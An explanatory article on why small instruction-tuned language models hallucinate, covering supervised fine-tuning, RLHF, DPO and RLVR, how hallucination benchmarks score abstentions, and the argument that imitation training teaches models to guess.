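# Hallucination in small instruction-tuned language models, with and without preference training

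## How small instruction-tuned models are made, and what hallucination means

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Small models, with roughly 15 billion or fewer, fit on a single graphics card and sometimes on a laptop.

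A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the text the model was given. For example, Alpaca, a chat model from Stanford with 7 billion parameters, gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alpaca* that Dar es Salaam is the country's largest city and was its capital until 1974, when Dodoma replaced it.

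Many people believe that small open models, whose parameters anyone can download, hallucinate more because their developers skipped the last stage of the training that commercial chatbots receive. Judging that belief requires knowing what each stage does.

### From base model to supervised fine-tuning

Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a total of about 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose smallest member has 0.6 billion parameters. The result of this training is a base model. Facts in the text leave traces in the parameters, and the facts the model can produce from those traces, without documents or search, are its parametric knowledge. A base model is awkward to talk to because it may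 continue a question with another question, as a list of questions would.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into something that answers. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer, and train the model to reproduce the answer. For a prompt x and an example answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

$$L_{SFT} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

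Here π_θ is the model with parameters θ, and each term is the log of the probability the model gives to the example's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens and use the prompt as context, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data in finished models.

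The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the exact words of the example answer, whether or not they are true. If the answer names Dodoma as the capital of Tanzania, training makes "Dodoma" more likely, and it would do the same for "Dar es Salaam" if the writer had put that instead. Because probabilities must sum to one, other answers become somewhat less likely, but the formula has no term that separates a correct paraphrase from a fabrication.

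### The preference stage

Preference training follows SFT and uses judgments about which answers are better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older form. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts and the ranking data about 33,000.

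The rankings train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For each pair in which people preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

$$L_{RM} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where r_w and r_l are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores cost 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points the cost drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the cost is 2.13. The reward model therefore learns to predict what the labelers would choose, which is a different thing from what is true. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also put helpfulness to the user first in the training labels and asked for truthfulness to come first only in the final evaluations.

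Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (typically one named PPO) changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; E[r(x,y)] - \beta \, KL(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{SFT})$$

E[r(x,y)] is the average score of the answers the model now gives. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the SFT model it started as, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. A reward model is reliable only on answers like the ones it was trained on, so without the penalty, training can lead the model to produce odd text that happens to score well.

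Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the best possible model under the RLHF objective is the reference model (normally the SFT model) with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the new model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that last term cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward-model loss:

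$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

So DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step is meant to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

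Some developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model again writes its own answers, but an automatic check determines the reward. For example, a program may compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run the model's code against tests. The Qwen team collected 3,995 problems with such checks. RLVR rewards the model only for passing the check. Checking an equation doesn't test whether the model can name the capital of Tanzania, so developers would need to add a factual check to reward that.

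In RLHF and RLVR, the model generates answers during training, and training makes the bad ones less likely. SFT can't correct the model's own bad answers this way because the model generates none during SFT. Whether DPO does depends on where its preference pairs come from. Rafailov and colleagues describe pairs generated by the SFT model itself, but they add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. The rejected answers may then be another model's mistakes, which the model in training might never have made. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a main difference between the methods is that RLHF generates new answers throughout training, while standard DPO uses a fixed dataset.

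### Two kinds of hallucination

The errors also come in two kinds, and studies do not always measure the same one. In the first, the user supplies no document and the model makes a false claim from memory (its parametric knowledge), as Alpaca did about Tanzania. In the second, the user supplies a text, such as a report to summarize, and the answer contains something the text does not support.

Ouyang and colleagues used the word "hallucination" only for invented material in tasks with a supplied text. Such material appeared in InstructGPT's outputs about half as often as in GPT-3's. The researchers tested claims about the world separately, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

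An answer can be true or faithful to its source without being both. If a travel brochure wrongly gives Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's current capital, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, while one that silently substitutes Dodoma is true but unsupported. This difference matters for arguments about causes, because lack of knowledge can explain false claims from memory but is a poor explanation for a wrong figure in a summary when the prompt contained the right one. It also affects what the model can do instead. A model that lacks a fact can abstain, meaning it declines to answer or replies "I don't know", whereas a model given the document usually has something correct to report.

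### Why the small models of 2023 stopped at SFT

In February 2023 Meta released the parameters of LLaMA, a set of strong base models, to academic researchers. Three chat models with no preference stage followed in March. Taori and colleagues built the first, Alpaca, from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand 175 human-written instructions and answers into 52,000 examples, which cost less than $500. Fine-tuning on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100. The data-software company Databricks (2023) then presented Dolly, a 6-billion-parameter model tuned from an older open base model in 30 minutes on one machine. The third, Vicuna, had 13 billion parameters. University researchers made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, at a cost of around $300 (LMSYS, 2023).

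Ouyang and colleagues had already put a 1.3-billion-parameter model through RLHF, so small models could have a preference stage. Computing power was not the main obstacle either, at least by the standards of a large laboratory. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the computation that RLHF added to InstructGPT as small next to pretraining. But an academic group did not have 40 contractors to rank answers, and RLHF is a fiddly procedure. According to Xiao and colleagues, it keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two, and the DPO paper appeared only in May 2023. Meanwhile, for a few hundred dollars, a group could get all the example answers it wanted from a larger model.

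Copying a larger model carried a legal risk, since OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. VentureBeat reported that Databricks avoided this risk by tuning Dolly 2.0 on more than 15,000 records that its own employees had written. Dolly 2.0 still had no training after SFT.

In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. This result made Alpaca look better than it was. The students also found hallucination to be a common failure of Alpaca "even compared to text-davinci-003", and a reader who picks the nicer of two answers without looking anything up can easily miss a factual error such as a wrong capital.

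### What small models go through now

Developers now normally combine SFT with other training. *WildTrace* describes modern practice as a combination of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and even very small models now get some of this. The 1.9-billion-parameter chat model in Bilibili's *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) went through SFT and then DPO. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, took both the "Think" and "Instruct" versions of their 7-billion-parameter model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The order varies. For Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) examines, the developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO and then added a final alignment stage.

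Qwen3 is harder to classify as "SFT only" or "with RLHF". The largest Qwen3 models went through reinforcement learning on verifiable problems, then through a broader round in which one of the rewards came from a model of human preferences. That round also rewarded accurate answers in tasks with retrieved documents, with the stated aim of reducing hallucination. The models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters went through neither round. The Qwen team first trained them on answers from larger Qwen3 models, which is close to what the Alpaca group did. It then had each small model write its own answers and adjusted the small model's token probabilities toward those of the larger model. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters has therefore been corrected on its own answers without a reward model, and any effects of preference training come indirectly, through the larger models.

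### The claim and its rivals

The claim under examination has a descriptive half and a causal half. The descriptive half is that small models with SFT alone hallucinate more than models that also had a preference stage. The causal half is that the missing stage is the reason. The evidence on the second half is mixed, so it is best treated as a hypothesis, and it competes with other accounts of the same errors:

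- Imitation teaches guessing. SFT trains a model to produce an answer of the expected form whether or not it holds the fact, and a later stage that scores the model's own answers can undo the habit.
- Small models know less, so more of what people ask falls outside their parametric knowledge.
- The fine-tuning data demand too much. Example answers, above all those from a larger model, contain unknown facts (facts that the small base model cannot reliably recall), and training on them teaches the model to assert things it has no basis for.
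- Ordinary preference training can itself reward confident errors, because people and reward models may favor a full and assured answer over an abstention.

All of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results when developers add a preference stage to a fixed model. If imitation causes hallucination, the stage should reduce it. If lack of knowledge causes it, the stage should leave the gaps in place, though it might still teach the model to abstain. If the SFT data causes it, different example answers should help even with no later stage. If preference training favors confident errors, the stage could increase hallucination.

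We cannot settle this by comparing two finished models from different developers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was larger than Alpaca, had a different base model with different pretraining text, learned from different example answers, and had further training after SFT. Any of these differences could have produced the gap that Taori and colleagues noticed, and one comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to a proper test with InstructGPT, training SFT and RLHF versions at three sizes from one family of base models. However, their main chart of hallucination rates pools the sizes.

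Models with a public checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) after every training stage allow a cleaner comparison. Ettinger and colleagues released such checkpoints for OLMo 3, along with the data for each stage, and *Represented but misread* uses stage checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B to follow changes step by step. Within one of these series, the size and base model stay fixed, but each stage has its own prompts, answers and loss. If hallucination fell between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the drop could not be due to size or pretraining, but it might be due to the new data as much as to the new loss.

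## How hallucination is measured in small models

Comparing checkpoints requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Hallucination benchmarks use quite different prompts, but much of the disagreement between them comes from how they score the answer "I don't know".

### The same answers under five rules

Suppose two models are given the same 100 factual questions. Model A gets 30 right and 70 wrong. Model B gets 25 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on the other 50.

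| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 30% | 25% | A |
| Wrong answers out of those attempted | 70% | 50% | B |
| Wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 33% | B |
| Right minus wrong | −40 | 0 | B |
| Score that counts abstentions as supported | 30 | 75 | B |

Accuracy favors A. Every other rule favors B, by margins that run from 20 points to 67.

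The two error rates differ only in the denominator. B attempted 50 questions and got 25 wrong, so its error rate on attempted questions is one half. It failed to answer 75 questions correctly, including 50 on which it abstained, so its error rate on those 75 is one third. The second rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't answer correctly, but not how often it fails to answer correctly.

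"Right minus wrong" gives an error the same weight as a correct answer, but some users would weight errors differently. If each error subtracts p points, A scores 30 − 70p and B scores 25 − 25p. B therefore scores higher for anyone who gives an error more than 1/9 the weight of a correct answer.

A third model that abstained on all 100 questions would have an accuracy of zero. It would also have a wrong-answer rate of 0% among the questions it did not answer correctly, tie with B on right answers minus wrong answers, and score 100 if abstentions count as supported. A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless the accuracy or the number of abstentions is reported with it.

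### Short factual questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, contains 4,326 questions that each have one short, checkable answer. A second language model, the judge, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results can be summarized with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts every question and answers 30% correctly scores 30. A model that attempts half the questions and answers half of those correctly scores 33, so abstaining gives it a small advantage even though it answers fewer questions correctly overall.

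*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes errors directly. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, and the researchers used the results of leading models to keep the set difficult. The model under test gets no documents and cannot search. The researchers instruct it to give only the answer and to admit when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

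The judge then sorts the replies into four grades. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four grades,

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

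The index is "right minus wrong" from the table, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly. Accuracy and the index can rank real models differently, as they do A and B. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures give an index of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku ranked higher on the index even though it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

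Artificial Analysis (2026) released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and fixed those that were ambiguous or wrong. The definitions are unchanged, except that the index is now called the "net score". GPT-5.6 Luna replaced a Gemini model as the judge. Scores fell by 2 points on average, and Artificial Analysis warns that they are not directly comparable with the old ones.

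Models with very different accuracy can have the same net score. A model with 10% right and 12% wrong scores −2, as does one with 40% right and 42% wrong. The hallucination rate can be low simply because a model rarely answers. On an older leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. Greater knowledge is very unlikely to explain this result in so small a model. When it didn't give the right answer, it almost always abstained or gave a partial one.

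The difficulty of the questions is also a problem. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and version 1.1 dropped the easiest. A model with 4 billion parameters can probably answer few of them, so small models' accuracies are likely to be similarly low. Differences in their net scores would then mostly reflect how readily each one abstains. The prompt also invites abstention. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can abstain when told to, but a user who types only a question into a chat window gives no such instruction.

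### Long answers, claim by claim

Short questions miss errors that appear in paragraph-length answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method for finding them. The method prompts a model with "Tell me a bio of" and a person's name, splits the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each statement against Wikipedia. If a model writes that Marie Curie was a physicist, born in Warsaw in 1867, who won three Nobel Prizes, the answer contains four claims. Wikipedia supports the first three but not the last, because she won two, so the answer scores 75%.

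In symbols, for an answer y with a list of claims A_y and a knowledge source C,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. Abstentions drop out of the average.

ChatGPT's score depended heavily on which people it wrote about, falling from 80% for those who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. Accuracy also declined toward the end of each biography, possibly because early errors lead to later ones. A test with one-line answers can't detect this decline.

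FActScore gives every claim the same weight and ignores whatever the answer leaves out. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from 2023, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Vicuna's biographies therefore averaged roughly 27 unsupported claims and 18 supported ones, compared with 10 and 7 for Alpaca. Vicuna hallucinates more if one counts errors, but about as much as Alpaca if one divides errors by claims. Min and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims next to the score, though later users haven't always done so.

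Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are a narrow sample of what users ask about. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), often shortened to WildHalu, uses 7,917 names of people, places, products and programs from real chatbot conversations. Because 52% of them had no Wikipedia page, the researchers checked claims against web pages found through Google. They computed the FActScore average and a strict score, which gives an answer 1 if all its claims have support and 0 if any claim lacks support or the model abstains.

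Claude 3 Haiku had the highest average score, 93.4% against 92.3% for GPT-4o, but it had abstained on 27% of the names. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led on the strict score. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the 5,891 names that all of the top five models had answered, GPT-4o moved ahead on the average too, with 95.1% against 93.7%, which showed that Haiku's lead had come from skipping hard names. Many of the claims were also trivially true, such as "The University of Cambridge is a university", which raises every model's average.

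Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, use 500 prompts each from WildHalu and the biography task, but they score an abstention as fully supported. Alibaba's finished 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model declined 243 of the 500 biographies, and 60.5% of the claims in the ones it wrote were supported. Its FActScore was 79.3% because each refusal counted as 100%. The paper also reports the number of refusals, the number of supported claims and the supported share, so readers can see how refusals affected the score. The original FActScore doesn't give abstentions this credit, so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

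### Errors by the automatic judge

Checking one biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4, so most studies use language models instead. The automated check can fail at any of three steps: one model splits the answer into claims, a search retrieves relevant passages, and another model decides whether the passages support each claim.

Min and colleagues compared several such judges with human checkers. One judge estimated that 58.7% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were supported, close to the human figure of 58.3%. For Perplexity AI, a system that searches the web before it writes, the same judge's estimate was 61.6%, while the human figure was 71.5%. Another judge, built on ChatGPT, was more accurate on individual claims but overestimated the overall share, giving 65.1% for ChatGPT's biographies, because its mistakes were mostly marking unsupported claims as supported. A judge's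 average can therefore be accurate even when many of its verdicts are wrong, if the errors cancel out, and how well they cancel depends on the kind of text. This complicates comparisons between training stages, because preference training can change a model's style as well as its accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues audited their judge by rereading the claims it had flagged as unsupported for three models and 50 names. Between 19% and 27% of these claims contained no actual mistake. Removing the false alarms would raise Llama-3-70B's reported average from 87% to about 90%. In a separate check of search-based models, the judge flagged a claim that a Canon camera's touch screen has 4.2 million dots, although the web page it was given listed 4,200,000. The audit covered only flagged claims, so it can't show how many false statements the judge missed. The rate of false alarms was similar for all three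 models, which suggests that false alarms may not distort rankings much. But all three were finished chat models, and the rate may differ for models at earlier stages of training.

Even a perfect judge would only determine whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that seven could be identified as unsupported only by reading the whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention the subject of the claim. One of the seven was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which may well be true.

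Abstentions are hard to recognize too. Zhao and colleagues searched for set phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "Unfortunately,". Such a search misses a small model's abstention if it is worded differently, and the fact-checker then treats it as a claim. Min and colleagues found a case of this among the 30, a sentence about how little information exists on the writer Zamfir Arbore.

Judging short answers is easier because the judge only compares a reply with a reference, but the grading instructions can still be inconsistent. The grading prompt that Jackson and colleagues printed defines a partial answer as accurate but not at the right level of detail, yet it counts "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is NumPy version 1.5.0. It also instructs the judge to accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 meters.

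### Invented things and popular misconceptions

UnknownBench avoids most fact-checking by asking about things that do not exist. Some of its questions concern made-up concepts and others rest on a false premise, so a model that answers them as though they were valid is hallucinating. The benchmark also includes answerable questions to detect models that refuse everything. Becker and colleagues use it to test refusals. However, the unanswerable questions may be too easy to recognize. A model can learn to refuse questions about strange-sounding names and still invent birthplaces for real but obscure people, which is where users are most likely to be fooled.

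Researchers have often compared training stages on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published it in 2021, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to test InstructGPT. TruthfulQA results are weak evidence about invented facts, because a model typically fails the benchmark by repeating a falsehood that appeared many times in its pretraining data, whereas it usually makes up a birthplace because the true one appeared too rarely.

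The effect of model size supports treating the two tests separately. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on their questions, but in the FActScore biographies, larger versions of Alpaca and Vicuna were more accurate than smaller ones. If both tests measured the same failing, the scores should have moved in the same direction as model size increased.

The scoring of TruthfulQA adds to the problem. In the multiple-choice version, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to listed true and false answers. The model writes nothing, so it cannot invent anything. In the free-answer version, a noncommittal reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The questions have also been public for five years, and example answers that debunk popular myths are easy to find. A model could learn to debunk myths during any training stage and still fabricate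 as many dates and names as before.

### Supplied documents and long conversations

For its leaderboard, Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, has models summarize documents using only what the documents contain. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the document supports it. Summaries that score below a cutoff count as hallucinated.

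The HHEM leaderboard and AA-Omniscience have little in common, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists both under factuality. Summarizing requires hardly any parametric knowledge, and a model can pass by copying a few sentences word for word. A small model can therefore do well on HHEM and badly on AA-Omniscience. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes summaries that contradict the source from those that add something it doesn't contain. A single hallucination rate counts a harmless extra fact the same as a reversed conclusion, and it also includes any mistakes HHEM makes.

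All of these tests stop after one reply, but in a longer conversation a model may build on its own earlier mistake. *HalluHard* (2026) starts from 950 questions in law, research, medicine and coding and continues each over several turns. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so the benchmark catches a real court case cited for something the court never decided. Hallucination rates varied with the model's capacity and the position of the turn in the conversation. Even Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models when the benchmark appeared, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and more than 30% with it. A much smaller model would probably fail so often that a modest improvement between two training stages would be hard to see.

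## The view that imitation teaches guessing and reward can unteach it

In April 2023, a month after Alpaca and Vicuna appeared, two researchers argued that training models only by imitation causes them to make things up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the creators of PPO, did so in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, which The Decoder summarized. Goldberg (2023) then set out the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

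### Two kinds of example answer

Schulman described a base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from its pretraining text. In his view, fine-tuning teaches the model to turn those facts into answers. One of his examples was the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". A base model almost certainly has that fact already, so training on the example strengthens the good habit of reporting what it has stored.

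His other example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, which is *Solo*. If the base model lacks that fact, SFT still raises the probability of "Solo", and this can teach the model to supply a film title whenever a question asks for one.

Goldberg allows that a model may just memorize the second kind of example. He considers this harmless but not very useful, because developers want SFT to generalize to questions outside the training data. If it does generalize, the model learns to give an answer even when it doesn't know the fact. Goldberg says that SFT "teaches the model to lie", but "guess" would be more accurate, since his argument doesn't depend on any intent to deceive.

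The problem remains even though both example answers are true. The SFT loss treats them alike, and the people who write the answers can't sort them because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Goldberg concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning, which he defines broadly as any method in which the model writes its own answers and receives an outside score for their quality.

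He makes this argument only for questions the model must answer from memory. When the prompt includes a document, the model and the writer of the example answer have the same source, so the mismatch mostly disappears. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that InstructGPT's SFT versions hallucinated less than its RLHF versions, but those figures come only from tasks that supply a text.

### Copying a writer who knows more

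Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, had given a more formal version of the argument in December 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning is another name for learning by imitation. Let h stand for a fact that the writer of the examples knows and the model doesn't. The model that imitates the writer best, given what it has, produces answer y to question x with probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

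This is the same as picking h at random, weighted by the probability the model gives each possibility, and then writing as if h were known. Suppose the model is asked where an obscure poet was born, and it gives Lviv 40%, Kraków 30% and Vilnius 30%. If the writer being imitated always knows the birthplace and states it plainly, the best imitation names Lviv in 40% of its answers and each of the other two cities in 30%, always just as plainly.

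Adding a few abstentions to the examples doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the writer of the examples abstains on 2% of questions, and the model can't tell from the questions which ones those are. The best imitation then also abstains on about 2%, even if the model doesn't know the answers to half of all the questions.

Copying a large model should make a small one hallucinate more, because the large model has facts that the small one lacks. More of the training examples then contain facts the small model lacks, like "Solo", and fewer contain facts it has, like "Sci-Fi". Schulman named the Alpaca recipe and predicted that a smaller network trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more often. Goldberg pointed out a second mismatch. If ChatGPT declined a question that the smaller base model could have answered, the copy learns to withhold a fact it has.

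Neither reported measuring this effect. This view also overlaps with the view that the fine-tuning data are too demanding, although on that view better-chosen answers could be enough without reward.

### The objection that training also adds knowledge

Another reader of the essay, posting as KastanDay, objected that Schulman treats the knowledge graph as fixed while the model learns to use it. But SFT often updates all the model's parameters, including those that store facts. Training on the Han Solo question might then teach the model that the film is called *Solo*, much as pretraining would have done, and people don't usually think that pretraining on true statements teaches a model to lie.

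The best reply starts from Goldberg's earlier concession about memorization. Learning the title of one film doesn't help a model name the next unfamiliar film, but a habit of supplying titles applies to both. The objection therefore holds only if SFT stores the new fact without strengthening the habit, and the loss doesn't favor one over the other.

Pretraining is also a poor example of harmless learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that a base model should make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the expected error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

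Still, the objection shows that the argument is incomplete. SFT could both add knowledge and encourage guessing, and we need experiments that train models on unknown facts to determine which effect is larger.

### When abstaining pays

A reward can treat a wrong answer differently from an abstention. Give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

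$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p - c(1-p)$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 0 the threshold is 0, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth making. With c = 1 the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with c = 3 only if its chance of being right is above three quarters.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance on 20 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on the other 50. If it follows the threshold exactly, the expected results are:

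| Penalty c | Answers if its chance exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41 | 59 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 18 | 2 | 80 |

The model has the same knowledge in all three rows. A penalty of 1 removes 45 errors and 5 correct answers. Raising it to 3 removes another 12 errors but also 18 more correct answers, which many users would find a bad trade.

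The first row counts against the view that reinforcement learning cures guessing by itself. If the reward only checks whether the answer is correct, c is 0 and the model should always guess. The penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks. Of the ten popular ones they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

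They propose writing the threshold into the question, so that a model reads that it should answer only if it is more than t confident and that an error costs t/(1−t) points. This is the rule above, solved for c. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

This assumes that the model can distinguish the 90% questions from the 10% questions. If it couldn't, its chance of being right on each would be the average, 41%. With c = 1, its best policy would then be to abstain on all 100, which would eliminate the correct answers along with the hallucinations.

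### Do small models know what they know?

Schulman thought that models could estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. One test is whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration isn't enough for deciding when to abstain, since a model with 41% confidence on every question above would be perfectly calibrated. The model must also have higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

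Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported the classic evidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, they had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, counted the correct answers, and trained an added output to predict from the question alone whether the model would get it right. For the 52-billion-parameter model, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.62 on math word problems.

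Performance generally improved with size, and the smallest models had the largest calibration errors. The main results come from a model well above the small range. But the experiment weakens one of Goldberg's premises, that the trainer doesn't know what the model knows. With enough computation, the trainer can find out by asking the model the same question 30 times.

More recent work reports better results for small models, though not for the smallest. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports an AUROC near chance for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.78 for one with 7 billion. Larger models did little better, with the 72-billion model reaching 0.81. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.79 on a set of school science questions, and Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.77. These results come from multiple-choice tests, and a question with four options is easier to handle than an open request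 for a birthplace.

An AUROC of 0.78 is useful but leaves many errors. If the model answered all 100 questions in the earlier example, it would get 41 right and 59 wrong. If its confidence scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that keeps 70% of the right answers leaves about 29 right and 17 wrong. That is much better than answering everything, but well short of the table's 36 right and 14 wrong.

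In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended questions, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. This included models with a billion parameters or fewer, and size made little difference. They propose that this happens because the pretraining loss penalizes miscalibration. A model that gives 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time could lower its loss by giving them less.

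SFT uses the same kind of loss, so by this reasoning it should do little harm. Nakkiran and colleagues tested one family built on Mistral 7B and found the base and SFT versions better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. This is consistent with the claim that imitation teaches guessing, because SFT can preserve the uncertainty in a model's probabilities while teaching it not to express that uncertainty in its text. The model in the poet example is calibrated too. It names Lviv in 40% of its answers, and if its estimates are good, Lviv is right in 40% of such cases. But a user who asks once reads one flat statement and doesn't see the other 49 answers, which would reveal the uncertainty.

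The DPO result is harder to reconcile with Schulman and Goldberg's view, because preference training is supposed to use the model's uncertainty but may damage it. Kadavath and colleagues saw similar damage in RLHF models, but flattening all the probabilities by one fixed amount mostly repaired it. This suggests the RLHF models were overconfident overall, but their probabilities still contained usable information about which answers were likely to be right.

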